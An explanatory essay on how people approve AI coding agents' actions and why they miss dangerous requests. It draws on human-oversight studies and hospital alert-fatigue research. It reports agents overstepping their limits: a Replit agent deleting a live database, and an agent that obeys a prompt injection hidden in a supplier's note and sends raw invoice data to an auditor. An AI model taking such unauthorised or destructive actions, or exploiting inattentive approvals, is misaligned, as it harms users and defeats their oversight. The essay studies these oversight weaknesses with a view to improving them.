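Agents that run day and night may need permission while the developer is asleep. If an agent needs approval at 1 a.m. and waits until morning, she loses the night's work, and if several agents wait, she starts the day with a queue of requests. She can instead grant broad permission before she goes to bed, but she won't know what the agents will propose. Manufacturers are moving towards asking for approval less often. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

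## Experiments on people approving AI agents' actions

Anthropic ran a coding study to measure how many harmful requests people catch, which can't be worked out from an approval rate. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated review stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

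### Testers against automated review

Anthropic reported that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other two figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers and automated review together stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than automated review alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that automated review blocked, but only 5 per cent of the 116 it missed. So a person checking whatever automated review let through would have added very little here, although 116 commands are too few to make the 5 per cent figure precise.

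Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Automated review blocked a constant share throughout. The decline accounts for only a small part of the testers' failure. If they had all refused at the early rate, 179 of them, instead of 143, would have stopped the command, and 874 would still have approved it.

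It's also unclear whether answering prompts caused the decline, because Anthropic does not say that it randomised how many prompts each tester answered before the dangerous one. If that command appeared halfway through each session, hasty testers would have answered more prompts by then than careful ones. If careful testers always refused 17 per cent of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5 per cent, the refusal rate would fall as the number of earlier prompts rose, even though nobody had become less careful. Longer sessions may also have involved different tasks.

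### Limits of the test

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a mistaken approval would have done them no harm. By Herley's argument about security advice, reading the prompts was therefore not worth the effort. Some testers may have read the command, recognised it as dangerous and approved it because it could only damage a test machine. Anthropic did not record the reasons for their answers.

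They also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. That could have made them more careful than they are at work, or more eager to finish the coding task. How much they knew about commands is also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison the next day, calls them developers.

The figures are only detection rates, and Anthropic published no count of false alarms for this experiment. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that a detection rate can fall because people have a higher threshold for responding, even if their sensitivity has not dropped. Testers who answered 50 prompts may have recognised dangerous commands as well as before but become more reluctant to refuse anything.

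The experiment supported a product change, so Anthropic had a reason to choose a test that its automated review would do well on. Clearly dangerous commands are probably easier for a model to catch than harmful ones that fit the task. But the sample of 1,053 was large enough that the true rate for testers like these, in these conditions, is very likely between 12 and 16 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, which makes sense only if people check much more carefully when they know the stakes are high.

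### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to share their data. A model rated any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 0 was a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

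Harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Automated review was not yet the default, so most people using it had chosen it, or their employer had. They may have been more experienced or reserved it for safer work. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that never produced a prompt, because many users had written standing rules that let almost any command run. Automated review sets aside the broadest of those rules.

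Selecting only flagged sessions could also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and that the safety systems catch all 6. If they flag 95 manual sessions in total and 250 automated ones, the harmful shares among flagged sessions are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, the same as the published figures. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or how often each mode was flagged, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened. On the other hand, automated review lets agents work for longer without stopping, which gives each session more opportunities for harm.

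### Yan's comparison of three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 actions, such as booking an airport ride for $35. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked: buying travel insurance or a lounge pass, reading bank transactions or private messages, posting publicly about the trip, deleting an old timesheet, and phoning the airport to confirm the flight.

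One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions before the study, letting 8 go ahead and sending 10 to the participant, including all 7 excess ones. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The 5 actions outside these categories ran automatically.

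| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the share of excess actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with standing rules than in the group asked to approve every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Before collecting the data, Yan had registered predictions that standing rules would save time overall and would match people's earlier preferences better than automated review. The results supported neither prediction. Setting the rules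 took about half a minute, which offset most of the time saved by answering fewer requests.

The rules did little because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask me first", 16 to "never" and 10 to "do it automatically". The 35 people in this group each faced seven excess actions, 245 in total. Of these, 31 fell under a "never" rule, 15 ran automatically and 199 led to approval requests. People approved 133 of those requests (67 per cent), while the group that saw every action approved 40 per cent of the same seven actions.

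Part of that difference comes from who received requests. Someone who refuses all access to her private messages would have chosen "never", so she would not have been asked about them. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer excess actions in total, because the total includes those that "never" rules stopped. People seem to have been more willing to approve after choosing "ask me first" than they would have been without any rules. They may have felt that the rule had already protected them, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Before the day began, participants had said what they wanted for similar actions. In 56 cases, someone said "never" to an action, set a rule of "ask me first", and later received the request. They approved 24 of these requests.

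Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so the people whose rules protected them least did not notice.

The study has several weaknesses. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people with standing rules afterwards, without random assignment, to even up the groups. These late additions did not create the shortfall against approving everything, which was 25 points among the first 94 participants, whom the software had assigned at random. All the actions were imaginary, and the three designs differed in several ways at once.

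Yan counted an action as excessive if the task hadn't called for it, whether or not it would do any harm, so the 60 per cent is not quite a detection rate. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88 per cent allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which was probably reasonable. They blocked 68 per cent of the other excessive actions. They also allowed 94 per cent of the required actions, so they were not just refusing everything.

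### Why the results differ

Yan's participants who were asked to approve each of 18 actions blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether the number of requests matters. Anthropic's testers caught less after more prompts, but Yan's participants did no better when automated review cut their requests from 18 to 10.

Session length cannot be the main reason for the gap, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused only 17 per cent, 43 points below Yan's figure. But length may help explain why cutting requests made no difference to Yan's participants, who took about 11 minutes over the whole study, including the questionnaires. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the vigilance decrement typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes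 of a task. If people's decisions start to get worse between 18 and 50 requests, cutting the number from 18 to 10 would not reveal it.

How often a bad action appeared probably mattered more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were excessive, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people watched for targets that were either frequent (16 in a block of just under two minutes) or rare (2 in a block). As the task went on, they missed fewer of the frequent targets, from 29 per cent in the first block to about 17 per cent by the end, but more of the rare ones, from 40 per cent to about 76 per cent. With so few rare targets, the last figure is rough.

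Yan's data complicate this explanation. Automated review removed only required actions, so 70 per cent of the requests it passed on were excessive, compared with 39 per cent when people saw every request. The share that people blocked did not rise. But they could not learn which of their answers were right, so they may not have noticed that excessive requests had become more common.

The requests also differed in wording. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is clear to anyone, unlike a shell command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the display matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient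 is approved and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

Volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. A fourth format presented the same facts as the log but explained the combined effect of the relevant steps in a sentence. Volunteers approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests with this format, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. Approvals of safe requests fell much less across the formats, from 92 to 86 per cent, so the fuller displays mainly helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 39 with the log and 33 with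 the fourth format.

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed only 12 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, so an inability to read commands probably doesn't explain their mistakes on its own. They did far worse when a familiar name hid the danger, approving `npm run analyze` 65 per cent of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script behind it sent data to an outside address.

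| Study | Requests per person | Share that were harmful or excessive | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | 50 or more for some | one per tester | 14% |
| Yan, approving every action | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 12 | 50% | 45% |
| Wauters, game players | about 10 | 34% | about 66% |

Wauters warns that the players knew they were looking for threats and that threats are much rarer in real use than in the game. Many players probably also came from the programmers' forum that had discussed the game. But anyone who can spot a destructive command in a few seconds when expecting one can judge it. If the testers had similar skills, most of them either did not look or did not care, and knowing more about commands would not have helped.

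How people understood their task may explain much of this. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Hossain and colleagues and Wauters also made approval the whole task. Anthropic's testers were producing code, and the prompts interrupted them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people overseeing agents under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced its output. Some kept approving actions while caring only whether the final result worked. Developers at work are in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, so Anthropic's figure, though flawed, is probably the better guide to how they answer prompts.

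The two studies agree more than they seem to on automated review, because in both the model recognised unwanted actions more reliably than people refused them. The model in Yan's study picked out all 7 excess actions but could only pass them to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Anthropic's version blocks an action itself and leaves the agent to find another way or ask. If Yan's model had blocked the actions it passed on, it would have stopped all 7 excess actions, but also 3 required ones.

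### Separating volume, tempo and repetition

None of these experiments can show whether people do worse because they get more requests (volume), have less time for each (tempo), or keep seeing much the same thing (repetition). In ordinary use the three increase together. An agent that works twice as fast sends twice as many requests in an afternoon, leaves half as much time for each, and shows the same approval box twice as often.

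Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a way to measure what past exposure does to people. They write about algorithms that advise doctors and other professionals, and found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools took repeated exposure into account. Their method is to randomise when each person starts and stops using the tool. At any moment t, the total effect of the tool is then

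τ = δ + Δ,

where δ is its effect on people using it for the first time at t, and Δ is the difference between people who have used it all along and those first-time users.

In an experiment on approval prompts, one group would answer prompts from the start of a session, while a second group's agent would run without any until the fiftieth minute. Both groups would then get the same dangerous request. Suppose the first group refuses it 5 per cent of the time and the second 17 per cent. An agent that never asks has nothing refused, so δ is 17 points, τ is 5 and Δ, the difference between the two groups, is −12. Both groups have worked for fifty minutes, so tiredness from the work itself cannot explain the 12 points. Wang and Baiocchi call Δ the habituation effect, but it would include learned trust and tiredness from answering prompts as well as habituation in the strict sense.

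Separating the effects of number, speed and repetition would take eight equal groups, one for each combination of conditions. Everyone would spend an hour on the same coding task. Participants would get either 10 or 40 requests in that hour and have either ten seconds or a minute to answer each one. The requests would be either nearly identical or varied in layout and kind of action.

The last request of the hour would be harmful and the same for everyone. No one would have seen a harmful request before it, so the groups could not differ in how often they had seen one. The researchers would also need to count how often people refused a matching harmless request, for the reason Skinner and Giesbrecht give. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between any two groups as large as that between 17 and 5 per cent, they would need about 100 people in each group, or roughly 820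 in all, which is fewer than Anthropic hired.

No experiment seems to have tested how the number, speed or repetition of approval requests affects people's decisions about AI agents' actions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes close by studying how often an agent should stop for confirmation, but its user study compared only one schedule of checks with a single check at the end. It tested the other schedules only in simulation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and calls for a study of real people to test the result.

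The nearest thing to evidence on speed comes from Wauters's game. Players improved over their first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, in games of every length, including those where they answered only a few commands. If the number of commands had caused the decline, it should have started at about the same command each time, so the approaching deadline is a more likely cause. However, a game's length depended partly on how well people played, because the game froze for a few seconds after each mistake.

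## Fewer, clearer and better-timed requests

No experiment has yet separated the effects of volume, speed and repetition, so anyone choosing a remedy has to guess which one is causing the harm. A developer who gets more requests than she can read needs fewer of them. If she reads each prompt and still can't tell what the command would do, she needs a clearer one. If she has stopped looking at the prompts, varied layouts and dialogs that make her interact with the important line can bring back some of her attention, but at 200 requests a day they take more time than she has.

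### When asking about everything lets more danger through

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* puts numbers on the case for asking less. A program called a guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes for risk, lets the low scorers run and passes the rest to a person. Her reliability r is the chance that she stops a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has had so far:

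r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

For the first C requests, where C is her capacity, r is 100 per cent and she catches everything. Each further request lowers r by two percentage points until it reaches 20 per cent after 40 more requests, and it stays there. The simulation used 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed a person's approval or should be blocked outright.

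| Her capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to pass to her | Danger that got through at that share | Danger that got through when she saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Harmless requests do damage by using up the reviewer's capacity while she is still reliable. Suppose her capacity is 25 and she sees all 125 actions. One extra harmless request at the start pushes every later request back one place. Her reliability is then two percentage points lower on each of the 40 requests over which it declines. Since two thirds of the actions are dangerous, she catches about half a dangerous action fewer on average. By contrast, letting a dangerous action run unseen late in the queue makes little difference, because she would have stopped it only one time in five. If the guard sends her 64 per cent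 of the actions, she gets 80 requests and answers about 15 of them at her lowest reliability, instead of about 60.

Nobody measured that curve, however. The slope, the floor and the perfect start are all assumptions, and the result depends on them. With a reviewer who never tired, the best-scoring policy was to pass almost everything to the reviewer, because this guard was poor at sorting hard cases and the simulation counted one missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a needless question. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers refused only 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas in Vance and colleagues' experiments people's attention partly returned overnight. In ordinary use, far fewer than two thirds of requests are dangerous. The simulation gives good reason to doubt that more requests always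 mean more safety, but its 64 per cent figure does not show how many requests a real guard should pass on.

### When to ask, search or withdraw a question

An agent could answer some of its questions itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who supervises several agents, each missing one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period an agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the fact, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

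Let p be the chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this is 30 per cent for the first search, 21 per cent after one failure and 4 per cent after four. An agent that has asked, and has nothing to do but wait, should keep searching as long as

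q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that she is available in a given period, so her average response time is 1/a periods. If a search costs 0.1, an answer and a period of delay cost 1 each, and she is available half the time, the agent should give up after five failed searches. If a search succeeds before she answers, the agent withdraws the question so that she doesn't have to answer it.

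In the model, a busy agent should often ask more than an idle one. An agent with nothing else to do should usually check the records before interrupting anyone. An agent with other work should often ask at once and carry on while it waits, because searching would take time from that work. In one example, adding a single unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent under the best overall policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the person's time.

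The order in which she should answer also depends on what else is in the queue. Suppose question A is urgent but its agent can probably find the answer by searching, while question B is less urgent and a search will probably fail. If only those two are waiting, she should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only she can answer, she should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third.

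Wang and colleagues designed a policy for when agents should ask a person a question, which includes the delay to other agents in the cost of asking. In 864 simulated cases, its total costs were on average 18 to 31 per cent lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it with language models doing purchasing tasks. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, agents sent three questions for every four tasks instead of four, and total costs were 11 per cent lower than under a policy that ignored the other agents. The saving varied widely across only ten runs, and it almost disappeared when the person was always available.

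In that test, a script took the person's place, so the answers were always correct and fatigue had no effect. The model also concerns missing facts, and permission is harder to look up than a fact. An agent can learn from old records which delivery date the developer wanted last time, but a record that she once approved a deletion doesn't show that she would approve this one.

### Sandboxes, plans and automated review

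A sandbox replaces many small decisions with one decision about limits. The operating system lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers, and the agent needs permission only to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. Both limits are necessary because, without the network limit, an agent following an attacker's instructions could send out passwords, and without the file limit it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. The limits also apply to any script that a command starts, so they work even for `python3 setup.py`, where the user can see almost nothing in the prompt about what the script will do.

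With the same reduction, the developer's 200 daily requests would fall to 32. At 45 seconds each, she could judge them in 24 of her 30 available minutes. The remaining requests would probably take longer than average, since the sandbox removes the routine ones. The 84 per cent figure also measures the drop in prompts, not accidents, and comes from staff of the company that makes the agent.

A sandbox would not have saved the only backup if the backup was inside the working folder. Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandboxed agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and that the sandbox for shell commands does not cover the agent's own file tools or the outside services connected to it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company redesigned some of its limits after failures, including some along network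 routes that the limits allowed. Users also have to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs, so they tend to widen the limits and seldom narrow them again. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the accident to limits that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

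Approving a plan also replaces many decisions with one, stated in ordinary language. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, so they seem to engage with them, but nobody has published how many harmful plans they catch. A plan can't cover what the agent encounters later. In the invoice scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a careful user would have approved the original plan, because the agent starts copying raw rows into the auditor's report only after it reads a supplier's note containing an attacker's instructions.

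Automated review takes the person out of most decisions. It caught far more of Anthropic's planted commands than the testers did, but it sometimes misjudges what people want. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, a rate that would mean less than one wrong block a day for the developer. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let 17 per cent through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic accepts that automated review is arguably a step backwards for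 someone who checks every action carefully.

These arrangements all spare the developer's attention by taking decisions away from her. With a sandbox, she decides about whole classes of action before seeing any of them, and with a plan, she decides before the details exist. With automated review, a model predicts what she would have authorised, using rules that the agent's maker wrote and that she can edit if she knows about them. She may never learn that the agent did something she would have refused. This is reasonable for deleting log files, but not for choices that depend on what she values, such as which of her messages a stranger may read.

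### Switching off low-value alerts

In a survey at Gunma University Hospital in Japan, 55 per cent of the doctors who responded said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them, though only a quarter of those invited took part. The hospital then removed two alerts that together interrupted prescribers about 13,000 times a month. One noted that a drug was powerful, and the other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription of seven or more drugs. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared prescriptions in the twelve months before and after the change. The share with powerful drugs fell slightly. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so the payment alert had probably helped a little. The researchers saw no harm to patients from the change, but they did not measure whether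 doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the purpose of removing the other two.

*Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, reports that in a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, staff gave 12 per cent fewer high-risk drug combinations when the system warned only about high-risk ones. The trial counted the dangerous combinations staff gave, which is better evidence than a change in how often they accept alerts.

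Acceptance rates can mislead because they rise when a hospital removes alerts that nobody accepts, even if doctors read the rest no more carefully. After a Baltimore hospital switched off its medium-severity drug interaction alerts, doctors accepted 7.4 per cent of the remaining medication alerts, up from about 5.3 per cent. Some or all of this small gain could come from counting fewer alerts rather than from doctors reading them more carefully.

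Information can be given to people without interrupting them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one hospital replaced an alert that had interrupted staff about 8,200 times a week with prompts built into their normal work. This cut interruptions to about 1,450 a week. The share of admitted patients with symptoms for whom staff ordered infection precautions rose from 23 to 61 per cent, and the average timing of the orders moved from about 20 minutes after the Covid test to a minute before it. There was no comparison group, and staff may have been getting used to the pandemic anyway, but the change in timing is consistent with the prompts reaching them while they were already thinking about infection.

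Prompts that don't interrupt people sometimes work less well. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't, and advised against switching the interruptions off. It mainly suggested waiting longer before repeating an alert that a clinician had postponed, or repeating it only two or three times per visit. Postponing alerts saved clinicians no time, partly because the same alert kept coming back.

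Reducing the number of alerts takes staff effort, and the gains can be modest. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, 2022) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed 84 alerts in detail, which cut the weekly total by more than 70,000, or 15 per cent. More than 380,000 a week remained. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* helps explain why hospitals seldom go further. Hospital staff interviewed for the study said that their organisation counted an alert as a success if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, whether or not it helped anyone.

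### A near-mandatory stop

If a danger is serious and well established, a hospital can instead make the alert very hard to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. Strom called it "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. When a doctor in the trial group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the system blocked the order unless the doctor certified, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needed both. Doctors in the control group got the hospital's usual intervention, which involved a pharmacist.

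The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the near-mandatory stop would so obviously work that denying it to anyone would be unethical. Nearly 2,000 clinicians eventually took part, and their orders set off 342 alerts. Clinicians who faced the stop dropped the order after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The board ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the group with the stop had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm.

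The trial counted an order as a success if the doctor did not place it again within ten minutes, whether the doctor had reconsidered or given up. A patient who needed the drug and didn't get it would also have counted as a success. A barrier can stop right and wrong requests alike, as the ten-second delay did in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments. The university's hospitals afterwards had a pharmacist call whenever a doctor ordered both drugs, and about 300 patients a year still received both, some for good reason. A pharmacist costs more than a dialog box, but can ask for the doctor's reason and be persuaded by it.

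An alert can cause harm even when people obey it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a study in which wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses around heart surgery. Hard stops may also depend on being rare. According to one study in a review that TechTarget reported, clinicians accepted a hard stop probably because they seldom saw it. If an agent required a written justification for every deletion, the developer would soon be entering the same one sixty times a day.

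### Prompts that state the consequence

Fewer requests won't help a reviewer who can't tell what a request would do. The best test so far of whether clearer prompts help is an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Each of the four prompt formats was used for 120 unsafe requests and 120 safe ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time to decide |
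|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 seconds |

The last format quotes the user's original restriction word for word and lists the file and recipient as the system recorded them, since an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. Just above the buttons, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. She can open the recorded steps that support that statement, and she judges whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

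Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. After adjustment, the summary sentence cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise. The summary seems to have saved people some reading, though both fuller formats felt much more demanding than the short description. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either format.

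The fuller prompts also made people refuse more safe requests. Suppose the developer gets 200 requests in a week, 4 of them harmful, and behaves as the volunteers did. With the last format, she would catch about one more harmful request than with the short description, but refuse about eleven more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the harm would be worse for her than eleven interruptions to the agent's work. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and someone who rarely sees a harmful request would probably approve more requests of both kinds.

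At 33 seconds each, 200 approval requests a day would take 110 minutes. If a sandbox had already cut them to 32, they would take about 18 minutes, so the developer would have time for clear prompts only after reducing the number of requests.

The summary also has to be accurate. A confident but wrong one might mislead the person deciding more than a bare command would, and the experiment did not test wrong summaries. In a separate test, the program that traces where each file came from found 89 per cent of the violations. When the program blocked actions without asking anyone, the number of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the program settle the cases it can and asking a person only when the evidence is incomplete, with the gap clearly marked.

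### Limits on load, breaks and planted tests

An employer can also protect the reviewer directly, most simply with a daily limit on requests. If the developer has time to judge 40 requests a day, the employer needs a rule for the forty-first. If it waits until tomorrow, the agent sits idle. If the software refuses it, some good work stops. If the software approves it without her, it could damage her database. The restaurant booking company OpenTable already faces this choice. When staffing is tight, it can adjust the point at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person, according to a source that Wang and colleagues cite. Passing on fewer cases reduces the staff's workload but leaves the agents to handle harder ones alone.

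Limiting the number of agents reduces the number of requests made, but it also reduces the work done, so few managers will like it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents work together. A company can add agents much faster than it can add people who understand what those agents are doing.

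Breaks and rotation are popular remedies, but the evidence for them is limited. In laboratory tasks, people start to miss more signals within the first half-hour, which favours short shifts for anyone whose whole job is reviewing requests. However, the Swedish nurses' ratings were nearly the same just before and just after a break, and no study seems to have tested either remedy on approval requests. A colleague who rotates in without knowing the project also needs longer to judge each request, and may not know, for example, that a folder holds the only backup.

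An employer could use planted tests to measure how reviewers' performance changes with load, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* had to assume. Suppose ten reviewers each get two fake harmful requests a day, which the software blocks whatever they answer. Fifteen working days would give 300 tests, enough for 100 near the start of the day, 100 in the middle and 100 near the end. Each detection rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, and the tests would take less than four hours of reviewing time in all. If detection fell from 60 per cent in the morning to 30 per cent in the afternoon, the employer would have a reason to limit reviewers' load, and could then check whether the limit worked.

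Planting two fake harmful requests in every 200 would probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, because harmful requests would be about a hundred times as common as at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer working alone would recognize fakes she had planted herself, so the agent's maker would have to plant them, as Anthropic did with its testers.

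## Whether an inattentive approval still counts

People will approve some requests without reading them, no matter what employers or software companies change. When a developer does this, the agent goes ahead, and her employer may hold her responsible as if she had made a decision. She could reply that she was in no position to decide anything at that moment.

### The argument that overload removes capacity

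Her reply would start from the rule that capacity is specific to one decision at one time. The philosophers Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, explain why the time matters by separating general abilities from specific ones. A golfer sitting in his office has the general ability to play golf but not the specific ability, because there is no course there. A specific ability requires an opportunity, which may be poor rather than missing. Someone who has hardly slept can still kick a flat football, but not well. Similarly, how well a patient can understand and reason at a given moment depends on how rested she is, how much time she has and whether anything is distracting her.

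On this view, the developer was generally able to judge a deletion but had a very poor opportunity to do so on her sixtieth prompt. Consent matters because it lets people run their own affairs. A patient's agreement permits surgery because the patient's own judgment supports the operation. If overload kept the developer from understanding or weighing the request, no judgment supported her click, and the agent had no real permission.

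The argument is sound in some cases. If a prompt expires after five seconds and she needs ten to work out what the folder contains, she can't judge the request however hard she tries. She also can't judge a script that the prompt doesn't show.

Most of her day is not like that. She can't judge all 200 requests in her 30 minutes, but she could judge any 40 of them. She could have read the sixtieth request by skipping another, so we can't conclude from her workload that she was unable to judge it. Her difficulty was that she couldn't know the sixtieth was the one worth reading.

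### An ability she did not use

The strongest objection is that she could have stopped and read the prompt. The agent would have waited, and a minute's delay would have made almost no difference.

The English courts take a similar view of people who can consider a fact but give it no weight. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) summarises the case of C, who refused dialysis after a suicide attempt, although it would probably have saved her life. Two psychiatrists thought she lacked capacity. Mr Justice MacDonald found that she had weighed her good prognosis against other things she cared about and was entitled to refuse. He held that a person who can weigh information but chooses to give it no weight is not "unable" to weigh it.

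Unlike C, who had thought about her prognosis, the developer never thought about the backup. Habituation may also have kept her from noticing the folder's name, which makes it harder to say that she chose to ignore it. But when Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues made people type the important line in a box they had been dismissing for minutes, many more of them noticed that the line had changed. Typing the line gave them no new information about the request, so they must have been able to read it all along. The developer could also have decided that morning to read every deletion request in full.

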